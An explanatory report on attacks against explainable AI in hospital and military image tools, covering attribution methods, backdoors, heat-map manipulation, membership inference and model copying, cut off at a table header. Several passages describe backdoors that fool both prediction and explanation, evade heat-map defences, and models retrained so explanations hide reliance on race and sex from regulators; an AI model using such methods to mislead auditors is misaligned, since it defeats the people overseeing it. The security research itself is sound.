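# Security and robustness requirements for explainable AI in civilian and military use

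## What is explainable AI, and what can an adversary do to it?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for an AI system's outputs. Most of the demand for it comes from the use of deep neural networks. A deep neural network computes its output from a very large number of numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers don't choose these parameters individually and learn very little from reading them, so they often can't say why a network labelled one scan a tumour and the next one healthy tissue. An explanation method produces a human-readable reason for the output, such as a coloured overlay on the scan or a sentence of English.

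Adversarial machine learning studies how to make such a model fail deliberately. It applies to explainable AI because explanations are also the output of a program, which an attacker can target. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, Noppel (2026) attributes this weakness to compression. Reducing a network's behaviour to a short list of scores requires heuristics, and an attacker who knows the heuristic can falsify the scores.

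### Who receives an explanation

An AI tool might check chest X-rays for a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Another might flag vehicles in aerial images for a military analyst. Both could draw the same kind of heat map over an image, but the people who need the heat map want different things from it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) sorts these people by role and works through a medical and a military case similar to these.

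| Role | Chest X-ray reader | Aerial-image tool | What the explanation is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Radiologist | Image analyst | Checking the output and passing on something usable |
| Decision-maker | Doctor, patient or both | Mission commander | Deciding well |
| Affected person | Patient | Whoever the system identifies as the target | Understanding or contesting the decision |
| Examiner | Medical regulator or auditor | Investigator or tribunal | Establishing afterwards what happened and who answers for it |

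Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about who decides in the hospital column, since the doctor answers for the advice but the patient chooses the treatment. The military column has a harder problem, because the affected person may be an enemy who wants to know how the system recognises vehicles in order to hide from it. An explanation that helps the analyst would also help the enemy. A person whom the system has wrongly identified is unlikely to see the explanation in time to object, so the investigator is the only reader on that person's side.

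### Kinds of explanation

The largest family of methods is feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its influence on the output. Most of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure computes the explanation for an already trained model. Here, f(x) denotes the model's output for an image x with pixel values x₁ to x_d, for instance the probability of a pneumothorax.

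The simplest attribution is the gradient, the rate at which f changes with each input:

∇f(x) = (∂f/∂x₁, …, ∂f/∂x_d)

If the gradient's entry for a pixel is 2, then brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.02. A common version drops the sign and keeps the largest value across the colour channels, so each pixel has one score. The gradient is quick to compute, but it measures sensitivity, which isn't quite the same as contribution. When a probability has levelled off near 1, the gradient is close to zero everywhere, even though something in the image must have raised the probability. Gradient maps of deep networks also tend to look like scattered dots. SmoothGrad reduces the scatter by averaging the maps of about 50 noisy copies of the image.

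Shapley values measure contribution directly. They come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who have cooperated. Let N be the set of n features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. The share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Feature i's share is the average change in the output when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. Suppose a toy X-ray reader uses two features, a visible lung edge (A) and a dark zone beyond it (B), and outputs 0.10 with neither, 0.40 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.90 with both. Feature A adds 0.30 if it is added first and 0.60 if it is added second, so its share is 0.45. Feature B adds 0.20 or 0.50, so its share is 0.35. The shares sum to 0.80, which is the difference between the output with both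 features (0.90) and with neither (0.10). Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, use this additive property to define feature attributions in general. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so for real inputs software such as SHAP only estimates the values.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces the model with a simpler one that imitates it near a single input. It works in four steps:

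1. Cut the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Query the model for its output on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from the list of missing patches. The weights in that formula are the explanation.

LIME doesn't need access to a model's internals, so an auditor can run it on somebody else's system. By default, it takes about 2,000 queries per explanation, according to Noppel. Like Shapley values, it has difficulty with photographs because there is no natural way to remove part of one. A greyed-out patch introduces a new object that was absent from the model's training data. Noppel reports a test on photographs of faces in which black filler patches made the model output "black hair" far more often, which skewed the explanations.

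Grad-CAM produces the smooth heat maps that many people now associate with the whole subject. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small filters. Each filter in a late layer yields a coarse map a_k that shows where in the image the filter responded. Grad-CAM gives each map a weight for the class c, namely the average gradient of that class's score over the positions i in the map, and then adds up the weighted maps and enlarges the sum to the size of the image:

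w_k = average over i of ∂f_c/∂a_{k,i}

heat map = enlarge( Σ_k w_k a_k )

Because the weights depend on the class, one picture has a separate heat map for each class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for "labrador" covers the dog and the map for "tabby cat" covers the cat. An analyst with the aerial tool could compare the map for "truck" with the map for "tank".

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input rather than a set of scores. The input is as close as possible to the original, but the model's output for it would have been different. For example, the tool would not have flagged the X-ray without this faint line. Such an explanation is also very nearly a set of instructions for fooling the model. Baniecki and Biecek point out that counterfactuals and adversarial inputs are closely related and differ in their purpose.

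Inherently interpretable models need no separate explanation method because a reader can follow how they work. The usual example is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. But trees and short rule lists suit tables of measurements better than raw pixels, and both tools here work on pixels.

Finally, an explanation can be a written rationale. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give the example of an analyst's screen that describes two trucks performing a loading activity, and they mention training a second network, adapted from image captioning, to write the explanations. Such explanations are easy to read but hard to check. In *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, Sheh and Monteath (2018) distinguish introspective explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from post-hoc rationalisations,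 which are produced separately to fit the decision, and warn that the end user may be unable to tell them apart.

### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought explainable AI into defence research with a four-year programme that began in May 2017 and ended in 2021. It funded eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. The intended users were intelligence analysts, who must decide which machine recommendations to pursue, and operators who send out autonomous vehicles. The programme started from the assumption that the most accurate models are the least explainable, which Gunning and Aha drew as a "notional" graph rather than a measured one. Some of the results were evidence against that assumption. *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Turek, the programme's last manager, lists a technique that used explanations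 to recheck a classifier's first guess and raised its accuracy on aircraft types from 87.5% to 88.9%. About 12,700 people took part in the user studies. They preferred systems that gave explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting them could hinder performance. In a study of pneumothorax images, radiologists learned to predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself, which suggests that explanations inform users about the model and only indirectly about the patient.

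### Attacks on machine-learning models

Besides ordinary hacking, AI systems face attacks that exploit how models learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, groups the main attacks on predictive models into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, with backdoors as a form of poisoning.

An evasion attack changes an input at the time of use so that a trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. The standard example is a stop sign altered so that a car's vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. In digital images, the change can be too small for a person to see.

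A poisoning attack corrupts a model's training data. Researchers demonstrated one against spam filters in 2008. If a filter learns from incoming mail, an attacker can send it spam full of ordinary business words, and after the next round of training the filter starts to block legitimate email.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of trucks with a small painted square on the roof to the aerial tool's training set, all labelled "no vehicle". The finished tool performs normally in tests but misses trucks that carry the square. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find the backdoor, because the attacker chooses when the trigger appears, and it may never appear at all. Work in the DARPA programme found that an approximate trigger could also set off a backdoor, so, as Turek notes, parties other than the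 attacker could exploit it.

Privacy attacks extract information without changing the output. An attacker who can only submit queries may be able to work out whether a particular patient's X-ray was in the training set. If the hospital trained the tool on patients with a certain disease, the answer reveals a diagnosis. Other attacks reconstruct training data or copy the model.

The danger these attacks pose depends on the threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who have full knowledge of the system, from black-box attackers, who have little or none and can at most send queries. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, but testing under them shows how a defence performs in the worst case, particularly against adaptive attacks, which attackers design using knowledge of the defence.

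### Faithfulness, stability and integrity

Explanations can help catch such problems. Noppel recounts a well-known case in which a classifier recognised horses by a horse photographer's watermark, and heat maps revealed this by highlighting the watermark. The maps were useful because they were faithful, meaning that they showed what drove the output. Faithfulness is easy to confuse with stability and integrity. Stability is the degree to which an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the explanation, the model or the data behind it.

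An explanation can be faithful but unstable. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). At (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51 and the gradient is (1, 0), so all the influence lies with the first input. At (0.50, 0.51), the output is still 0.51, but the gradient is (0, 1), so all the influence lies with the second. Both gradients are correct, because the model's gradient changes abruptly where the two inputs are equal. Deep networks have many such abrupt changes.

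An explanation can also be stable but unfaithful to the model. A method that shaded the lungs on every chest X-ray, whatever the model computed, would be an example, and radiologists might well like it. Baniecki and Biecek describe the randomisation test, which checks for this by replacing the model's learned parameters with random ones and seeing whether the heat map changes. A map that stays the same can't be showing anything the model has learned. The test also showed that people who judge maps by eye tend to favour ones that merely look convincing.

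Integrity is also distinct from faithfulness. If the backdoored aerial tool misses a truck and the heat map highlights the painted square, the explanation is faithful even though someone has tampered with the model. Several defences rely on this and search heat maps for suspicious bright spots, which gives the attacker a motive to forge the heat map too. Explanations can also be wrong without any tampering, as they were in the test with the black patches.

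### Robustness and resilience

A system is robust if it keeps a specified behaviour under a stated range of changes, accidental or hostile. For the X-ray reader, the behaviour might be that both the diagnosis and the heat map stay the same, and the range might cover a different scanner, a slightly tilted patient, and any alteration of the pixels up to a fixed size. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies both the behaviour and the range. A tool's heat map can also change under alterations that leave its diagnosis the same.

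Resilience is the ability to detect a failure that robustness did not prevent, limit its harm and recover from it. A resilient X-ray service might detect that its heat maps have begun to cluster in the corners of the images, send those scans to a radiologist without the tool's output, and go back to an earlier version of the model. Engineers test robustness by varying the inputs and watching for failure, but to test resilience they have to cause a failure and time the response.

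A system in hostile surroundings needs both, because the defences are mostly empirical. Vassilev and colleagues contrast them with modern cryptography, where some methods have been proven secure under stated conditions. The widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs. Engineers adopt many protections because they appear to work, but a new attack can defeat them.

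## How can explanations be manipulated, and what do they give away?

An explanation depends on the input, the model, the training data and the software that connects them. An attacker can interfere with any of them, and Noppel sorts the published attacks by where they interfere.

In most of the research, the attacker alters an image before it reaches the model, usually within a limit that keeps the change invisible. Someone with access to a hospital's image archive could alter each X-ray separately. An enemy who wants to mislead the aerial tool faces tighter restrictions. They probably can't edit the image file, but they can paint the roof of a truck, and the same paint has to work in every photograph.

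Researchers have done much less with training data. Noppel describes one attack that surrounds chosen examples with altered ones, which takes considerable effort and changes only a few explanations. Noppel also describes a master's thesis in which the attacker had to alter the entire training set, and switching to a different model of graphics card made the attack fail.

Attackers can manipulate explanations more effectively by changing the model directly. A contractor who retrains the model could do this, but would have to keep it about as accurate as before because the customer's acceptance test would reveal a drop in accuracy. The most powerful attacker controls the whole system, including the software that produces the explanations. A provider with this control can give an auditor misleading explanations.

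### What the attacker is after

The attacker may want to change the explanation, the prediction or both.

| Aim | Chest X-ray reader | Aerial-image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the prediction, change the explanation | The tool correctly reports a pneumothorax, but the heat map covers the shoulder | The tool correctly flags a truck, but the heat map covers the field beside it |
| Change the prediction, keep the explanation | The tool misses a pneumothorax, and the heat map looks ordinary | The tool labels a tank as a truck, and the heat map still covers the vehicle |
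| Change both | The tool reports a pneumothorax in a healthy lung, and the heat map picks out a skin fold as the lung edge | The tool misses a truck, and the heat map picks out an empty road |

A misplaced heat map could lead a radiologist to doubt a correct diagnosis, and an ordinary-looking one can hide an attack on the prediction. Noppel built backdoors that controlled both the prediction and the heat map, and they got past SentiNet and Februus, two defences that search heat maps for backdoors. A version of the attack also worked on an Android malware detector. In another variant, the attacker poisons the training data to control the prediction, then alters each input at the time of use so that the heat map suits that image.

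Attacks can also be targeted, where the attacker tries to produce one particular heat map, or untargeted, where the attacker only tries to make the heat map as different as possible from the original.

### Why a small change can redraw a heat map

A model's output can stay almost level while its slope swings widely. Take a toy model with two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 0.1 sin(100 x₁)

The second input drives the output steadily, and the first adds a low, very rapid ripple. The gradient is

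∇f = (10 cos(100 x₁), 1)

At x₁ = 0 the gradient is (10, 1), so a gradient map gives the first input ten times the score of the second. If x₁ moves to about 0.0157, the output rises by only 0.1, but the gradient becomes (0, 1) and the first input's score drops to zero. An attacker could keep the output unchanged by also lowering x₂ by 0.1. If x₁ moves on to about 0.0314, the ripple returns to zero and the gradient is (−10, 1), so the first input now appears to lower the output as strongly as it appeared to raise it at x₁ = 0.

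The ripple is only 0.1 high and barely affects the output. But a gradient map displays slope, and the ripple's slope is its height multiplied by its frequency, 0.1 × 100 = 10.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, describe this effect in terms of curvature. All the inputs that give a model the same output form a surface, much as all the points at one altitude form a contour line on a map. The gradient is perpendicular to that surface. An attacker who moves the input along the surface keeps the output constant, and wherever the surface bends, the gradient turns. If n is the gradient scaled to length 1, then

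‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q)

Here p and q are two nearby inputs with the same output, d is the distance between them along the surface, and λ_max is the strongest curvature in the area. In the toy model the curvature reaches 1,000, so the contour line bends as tightly as a circle of radius 0.001.

The formula's upper limit is too high to be useful for the toy model. Over a distance of about 0.1, it allows a change of about 100, although two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. The limit is more informative for models with low curvature, where it guarantees that a short move along the surface can't turn the gradient very far.

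Ordinary image networks consist largely of units that output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input through unchanged. Each unit puts a kink in the output where it switches on, and the curvature at a kink has no limit. The theorem therefore applies to networks with slightly rounded kinks, and Dombrowski and colleagues use it to argue for a defence that rounds the kinks further.

The number of pixels makes matters worse. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, analyse a very simple model, S = g(w·x), which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curved function g. A small change δ in the input alters each gradient score by the relative amount

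(w·δ) × g″(w·x) / g′(w·x)

Suppose the attacker changes every pixel value by the same tiny amount ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Then w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are all equal in size and the weight vector has length 1, that sum is the square root of the number of inputs. It is about 55 for a 32 × 32 colour image and about 388 for a 224 × 224 one, so the same invisible change per pixel has about seven times the effect on the larger image. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found small images harder to attack than large ones.

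In this simple model, the change to the input that most disturbs the explanation also most disturbs the prediction. In deeper networks these can be different changes, so an attacker can alter the heat map without changing the label.

### Experiments on images and tables

Ghorbani and colleagues tested their attacks on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The attacker had white-box access to the network and could change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. The attacks never changed the predicted label, but in one photograph of a trailer truck, they moved the heat map from the truck to a cloud above it.

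When random noise of the same strength was added, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the heat maps changed little, but a ranking of individual pixels is unreliable even without an attacker. Deliberate attacks were far more effective and also moved the centre of the map.

The same researchers attacked a different kind of explanation, which lists the training images that most influenced an output. They tested the attack on 200 images, using a classifier that distinguishes roses from sunflowers. After the attack, on average only two of the original five most influential training images were still in the top five.

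Dombrowski and colleagues attempted the harder task of producing a heat map of their choice. They took pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and altered one until its heat map resembled the other's. They did this for 100 images with each of six explanation methods, again with white-box access. The altered photographs looked like the originals, every classification stayed the same, and the network's output typically changed by around 0.001. They also produced a heat map that spelled out the words "this explanation was manipulated".

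These attacks need a separate calculation for each image. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, gave the attacker control of the model instead. They retrained three image networks so that the heat maps changed for all images, including ones the attacker had never seen. When they retrained against Grad-CAM, between 67% and 99.9% of the heat maps for 10,000 test photographs passed the researchers' threshold for a successful deception, depending on the network and the kind of change. The accuracy fell by 2 percentage points or less.

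Heo and colleagues had less consistent results when they tried to swap the explanations for two objects in one picture, so that the map for "elephant" covered a fire engine and vice versa. This worked about 95% of the time with one network and one explanation method, but almost never with another network.

In one example that uses tabular data rather than images, a model predicted people's incomes from census records, and its explanations gave high importance to race and sex. After retraining, the explanations no longer gave these high importance, and the model's accuracy was essentially unchanged. A regulator who received only the retrained model would have no earlier explanations to compare with the new ones.

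Newer kinds of model have the same weakness, though the evidence needs careful reading. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) attacked three versions of CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. CLIP's heat maps show which patches of the image best match a word. The attacker needs the model's gradients, which anybody can compute because CLIP's parameters are public. On ImageNet, the overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack fell to 0.45–0.55, where 1 means no change. The largest reported change in any class probability was 0.004.

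The overlap figure is the number of patches highlighted both times, divided by the number highlighted at least once. An overlap of 0.45 means that about 62% of the highlighted patches stayed the same. The effect was weaker on Flickr30k, another collection of photographs, where the overlap was between 0.73 and 0.87. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the component that steers the heat map, because in one comparison a version of the attack without it disturbed the heat map slightly more than the full attack did.

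The figure of 0.004 also does not show that the predictions stayed the same. CLIP's probabilities in these tests were spread so thinly that small changes could reverse a decision. When Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary evasion attacks for comparison, the label changed even though the probabilities moved by only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Their own attack preserved the label in the two cases in that comparison, but they do not report how often it did so across ImageNet as a whole.

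Attackers who don't have the target model's parameters can sometimes use a related model instead. Babadi and Karimipour altered images to attack one version of CLIP and tested them on other versions, where the overlap was between 0.59 and 0.86. The effect was weaker than direct attacks usually achieved, but it didn't require access to the target model.

### Is the explanation wrong, or is the model fragile?

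Ghorbani and colleagues argue that a gradient map remains faithful to the network even after their attack changes the map. A gradient map measures how sensitive the network is at one particular input. The attack changes the input, and the new map correctly measures the sensitivity there. The maps are unstable because the network itself is fragile.

This seems right for gradient maps of altered images. It also means that a better explanation method won't make a fragile network less fragile, and that a method that hid the fragility would be less faithful. But a radiologist wants to know which part of the scan supports the diagnosis, and a map that changes when the scan is invisibly altered is a poor guide to that, even if it describes the network accurately.

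The objection is weaker for retrained models. Heo and colleagues disturbed pixels in the order a heat map ranked them and measured how quickly the model lost confidence in its prediction. When they used the original map's ranking, the original and retrained models lost confidence at almost the same rate, so the retrained model still relied on much the same pixels. The retrained model's own maps were worse than a random ranking at identifying the pixels that mattered. Retraining had therefore made the explanations wrong, at least for the one network and explanation method they tested this way.

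### Finding out who was in the training data

Explanations can cause harm even when they are accurate and nobody has tampered with them, because they reveal information that the prediction alone doesn't. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review 25 studies of attacks that use this information. They argue that the fair way to measure the leak is to run the same attack with and without the explanation, and note that many studies change several other things at once.

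*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) studies membership inference, an attack that works out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker has the record and can submit it to see the prediction and its explanation, but doesn't know the model's parameters. Half of the records tested came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

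One of their attacks looks only at how widely the scores in the explanation are spread around their average φ̄:

Var(φ) = Σᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)²

The attacker picks a threshold and guesses that a record was in the training data if the spread of its explanation is below the threshold. With a threshold of 1, for example, the attacker would guess that a record with the explanation (0.2, 0.1, 0.3), which has a spread of 0.02, was in the training data, and that a record with the explanation (2, −1, 2), which has a spread of 6, was not.

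This works because training pushes the boundary between classes away from the training examples. The model is usually confident about those examples and its output is nearly flat around them, so the gradient scores are small. New records more often land near the boundary, where the output is steep. The connection disappeared in artificial data with few features, and it weakened again with a very large number of features because the model failed to learn.

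Explanations that list influential training records leak far more, because they display the private data directly. Shokri and colleagues used them to recover almost the whole training set when the records had many features. Unusual records influence a model more than typical ones, so members of minorities were at particular risk.

Later researchers have found stronger attacks, but the results vary a great deal. Oksuz and colleagues report the following cases:

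- On one set of image data, an attack guided by heat maps identified between 2.2% and 3.7% of the training records while wrongly accusing 0.1% of outsiders. With 10,000 members and 10,000 outsiders, that would be 220 to 370 correct identifications and about 10 mistakes. A version without explanations also improved a lot on older attacks, so the heat maps deserve only part of the credit.
- On one set of credit data, the distance from a record to its counterfactual identified 5.1% of members at a false-alarm rate of 1%. In several tests on two other datasets, the same approach was close to guessing.
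- On recordings of brain activity, adding counterfactuals raised the accuracy of an attack from 58% to 77%.

*DeepLeak* (2026) covers 15 explanation methods and reports up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier attacks of this kind found. According to Oksuz and colleagues, the sensitivity and sparsity of the scores predicted leakage better than the choice of method did. A hospital therefore can't rely on a method's good reputation to prevent leakage.

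Inherently interpretable models can also leak information about their training data. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, cites an evaluation in which membership inference succeeded more often against decision trees and simple models trained to imitate a complex one than against the complex models.

### Reconstructing a patient's record

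An explanation can also expose the person it is about, whether or not that person's data was used in training. The simplest case is a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If an absent feature takes its average value, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight, xᵢ the patient's value and x̄ᵢ the average. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can work out the patient's value. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.02 for each year of age, the average patient is 50, and a report attributes 0.5 of the score to age. The patient is 75.

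An attacker can't make such an exact calculation for complex models, but can learn an approximate one. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, the attacker submitted invented records to a service, learned how the explanations related to the inputs, and then estimated the private features behind another person's explanation. The researchers demonstrated this on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Methods that stop a model from memorising its training data wouldn't have prevented this attack, because the victim's record didn't need to be in that data.

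Heat maps can also leak information about the images they explain. Attackers who had both a prediction and a heat map reconstructed the original image better than those who had only the prediction. *DeepLeak* lists faces among the things such attacks can recover. In another study, researchers inferred people's race or sex from explanations even when the model had never received that information, because other features were correlated with it.

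For a hospital, this means that a stored explanation is itself medical data. Removing the scan and the patient's name may not make a heat map in a referral letter or software log anonymous, because the heat map can help an attacker reconstruct part of what was removed.

### Copying the model

Explanations can also help an attacker copy the model. A linear model f(x) = w·x + b has the same gradient, w, at every input. One gradient map therefore contains all its weights, and one output is then enough to calculate b. An attacker who sees only a yes-or-no label learns much less from each query.

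Milli and colleagues extended this to neural networks. They proved that, under certain conditions, a network with d inputs and one layer of h hidden units can be reconstructed from a number of gradient queries proportional to h log h. With labels alone, the number of queries has to grow at least in proportion to d × h. For a network with 100 hidden units and 784-pixel input images, h log h is a few hundred and d × h is 78,400, before constant factors. In an experiment on handwritten digits, their copy needed 10 gradient queries to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 1,000 label queries.

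This comparison slightly overstates the gradient attack's advantage, since one gradient contains a number for every pixel and one label is a single answer. Larger networks also take much more work to attack. Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack on a model for small colour photographs that needed 2.5 million queries to reach an accuracy of 81% with gradient explanations, and 20 million without them. That is an eightfold reduction, but a service would almost certainly notice either number of queries.

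Counterfactuals help attackers copy a model in a different way, by showing where its output switches from one decision to another. On tabular census data, one attack used 1,000 queries to build a copy that agreed with the original about 93% of the time. Other researchers have reconstructed decision trees exactly. These attacks may be harder to spot, because a modest number of requests for counterfactuals can look like ordinary use.

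How much an explanation gives away also depends on its form. In one study, pixel-level LIME and SHAP explanations gave too little information to copy an image model, although the same attack worked well on several tabular datasets. Smoothed gradients helped attackers copy models more on some image datasets than on others. A coloured overlay on a radiologist's screen probably gives away much less than a programming interface that returns the raw numbers.

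None of the 25 studies concerns a classified military model, so the risk to such models can only be inferred. If an armed force let its allies use the aerial tool through a service that returned labels and gradient maps but kept the parameters secret, an enemy with access to an ally's account could use the maps to build a copy. The copy would provide the gradients that most of the attacks on images require, and the enemy could test camouflage on it without querying the real service again. Membership inference could also indicate whether a particular aerial photograph was in the training data, which could reveal what the force had been watching. Withholding the explanations would reduce these risks but not remove them, because an attacker can approximate the explanations from the predictions alone.

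## What does it mean for an explanation to be robust?

A heat map nearly always changes a little when the image changes, and it should change a lot when the image shows a different patient. A requirement for robust explanations must therefore specify which images it covers and how much change it allows. Noppel builds formal definitions from these two parts.

Let h(x) be the explanation for an input x, F(x) the class the model predicts, d the distance between two inputs and D the distance between two explanations. A definition of robustness specifies which pairs of inputs, x and x̃, to compare and what condition their explanations must meet.

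| Part of the definition | Option | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Which pairs it covers | Nearby inputs | d(x, x̃) ≤ r |
| Which pairs it covers | Same predicted class | F(x) = F(x̃) |
| What must hold for their explanations | Equal | h(x) = h(x̃) |
| What must hold for their explanations | Within a fixed distance | D(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ ε |
| What must hold for their explanations | Within K times the distance between the inputs (Lipschitz continuity) | D(h(x), h(x̃)) ≤ K · d(x, x̃) |

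A definition can select pairs by distance, class, both or neither, and apply any of the three requirements to them, which gives twelve possible definitions. Noppel also allows one explanation to be rescaled before the comparison, so a heat map that has only become fainter overall counts as unchanged.

For the X-ray reader, a typical definition would be that whenever two X-rays differ by at most r and receive the same diagnosis, their heat maps differ by at most ε. Dombrowski and colleagues and several later groups use definitions of this kind. The definition only compares X-rays with the same diagnosis because "why is this a pneumothorax?" and "why is this lung healthy?" are different questions and may have different answers.

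### Which definitions imply which

Equality is the strictest requirement, since equal explanations also satisfy the other two. A definition that holds for all pairs of inputs also holds for nearby pairs. If two inputs are at most r apart and their explanations differ by at most K times the distance between the inputs, the explanations differ by at most K × r. With r = 0.1 and K = 5, the limit is 0.5.

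The reverse doesn't hold, because a fixed limit permits sudden jumps. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂), the earlier example of a faithful but unstable explanation, jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) where x₁ = x₂. These gradients are about 1.41 apart, so the explanation always meets a fixed limit of 1.5. But the inputs (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) are only about 0.014 apart, so K would have to be at least 100. A pair ten times closer together would require a K of at least 1,000, and no K is large enough for every pair.

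Noppel considers three of the twelve definitions too strict to use:

- equal explanations for all inputs
- explanations within a fixed distance of each other for all inputs
- equal explanations for all inputs of the same class

Either definition that covers all inputs would require much the same heat map for every X-ray. Requiring equal explanations within a class would give every pneumothorax the same heat map, even though one patient's may be in the left lung and another's in the right.

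Requiring the same explanation for any two inputs within a distance r of each other would also force all inputs to have the same explanation. Anyone can turn one X-ray into any other by a series of steps shorter than r, and if no step changes the explanation, all X-rays have the same one. The requirement is only useful around a particular image, where a network's gradient may be constant for a short distance.

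Guarantees around individual images also don't imply a general guarantee. A value of r that works for one X-ray may be too large for another near the boundary between two diagnoses, and there may be no value above zero that works for all of them. Noppel notes that Dombrowski and colleagues overlooked this.

### Measuring the difference between two explanations

These definitions give a yes or a no. In practice, engineers usually want a number, such as the share of pairs that pass or the largest change found, and for that they have to choose a measure of difference. There is no agreed standard. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, found 362 publications on automatic ways to evaluate explanations and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The following measures of similarity or change are common:

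- **Top-k overlap** is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common.
- **Rank correlation** compares the order of all the features. Spearman's version is 1 − 6Σδᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)), where δᵢ is the difference between feature i's two ranks and n is the number of features. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.
- **Cosine similarity** compares the proportions of the scores and ignores their overall size.
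- **The Lipschitz ratio** is the distance between the explanations divided by the distance between the inputs.

Suppose two inputs are 0.1 apart. The table compares a large change in their explanations with a very small one.

| Measure | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) → (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.35, 0.34, 0.31) → (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
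| Cosine similarity | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Lipschitz ratio | 7.1 | 0.14 |

For the large change, the distance between the explanations is √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and dividing by 0.1 gives 7.1. Top-1 overlap suggests a complete failure, while top-2 overlap suggests no change. Rank-based measures also can't distinguish the large change from the small one, because the same two features swap places in both.

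*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points to a way of choosing a measure for comparing explanations. An explanation can only be accurate or inaccurate relative to a definite claim, and a list of scores can be read as a claim about how much the output changes with each feature, how the features rank, or only which ones are most important. The same reasoning suggests using a distance for the first claim, rank correlation for the second and top-k overlap for the third. If radiologists only look at the brightest patch of a heat map, top-k overlap is probably closest to what they see.

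The Lipschitz ratio also depends on units. The same change in pixel values is 255 times larger on a scale from 0 to 255 than on a scale from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 255 times smaller. A limit on K is therefore meaningful only if the scale is stated. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes alternatives that use relative distances. These can also use the change in the model's internal representation or output instead of the change in the input.

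For heat maps, researchers often use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two maps A and B patch by patch:

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the average score in a patch, σ² is the variance and σ_AB is the covariance, which measures whether the two maps rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the range of the scores. The formula equals 1 when the two maps are identical.

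Robustness scores also depend on how the test inputs are chosen. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation for any input within a distance r, but *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for document-reading models, estimates it from random changes to the input. Ghorbani and colleagues found deliberate changes far more damaging than random ones of the same strength, so such an estimate can be much too low. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) is more explicit, defining its stability score as an average under small, non-adversarial noise. Such a score could help a hospital judge the effect of scanner noise, but it is of little use for judging the effect of an attack.

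Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, show how much these choices matter for chest X-rays. They changed the model rather than the input, comparing each image's heat map before and after the final stage of training for three networks and two relatives of Grad-CAM. They used 2,430 images that all the networks classified correctly at both stages. Overlap here is the measure used in the CLIP experiments, where 1 means no change, not top-k overlap.

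| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
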